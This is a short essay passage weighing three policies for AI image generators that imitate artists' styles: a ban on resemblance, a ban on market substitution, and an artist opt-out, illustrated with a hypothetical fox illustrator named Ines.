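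A ban on resemblance would cover descriptions as well as names. It works fairly well for characters, because people mostly agree on what Mario looks like, the law already protects him, and a generator can still give the user a different plumber. For styles, a company would have to decide how closely an image may resemble an artist's work. If it used the network that Somepalli and colleagues built, the network's closest match would belong to the wrong artist about a third of the time, even for real paintings. The ban would also affect other painters who had worked in ink and gold leaf for years. It could stop Ines from using the generator to sketch her own covers, unless she could prove who she was.

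A ban on market substitution would most closely address the harm that Ines complains of, but a developer can't apply it by looking at the picture, because the same fox could go on a child's birthday card or a bestseller. The developer could forbid commercial use of imitations in its terms, though it would rarely find out about breaches. If the publisher would have accepted any attractive fox, Ines can lose the commission to a picture that looks nothing like hers, and no rule about style can prevent that. Licence fees for training data could compensate her, but they wouldn't help Miyazaki if he objects to the association.

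An opt-out would let artists decide which of these concerns matters to them. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI already offered public figures a way to opt out of being depicted by the generator. Ines could ask the company to refuse her name and any close description of her work, while an artist who enjoys being imitated could choose not to opt out. The company would still have to judge what counts as a close description and find some way to protect the illustrator down the road who paints foxes much as Ines does.
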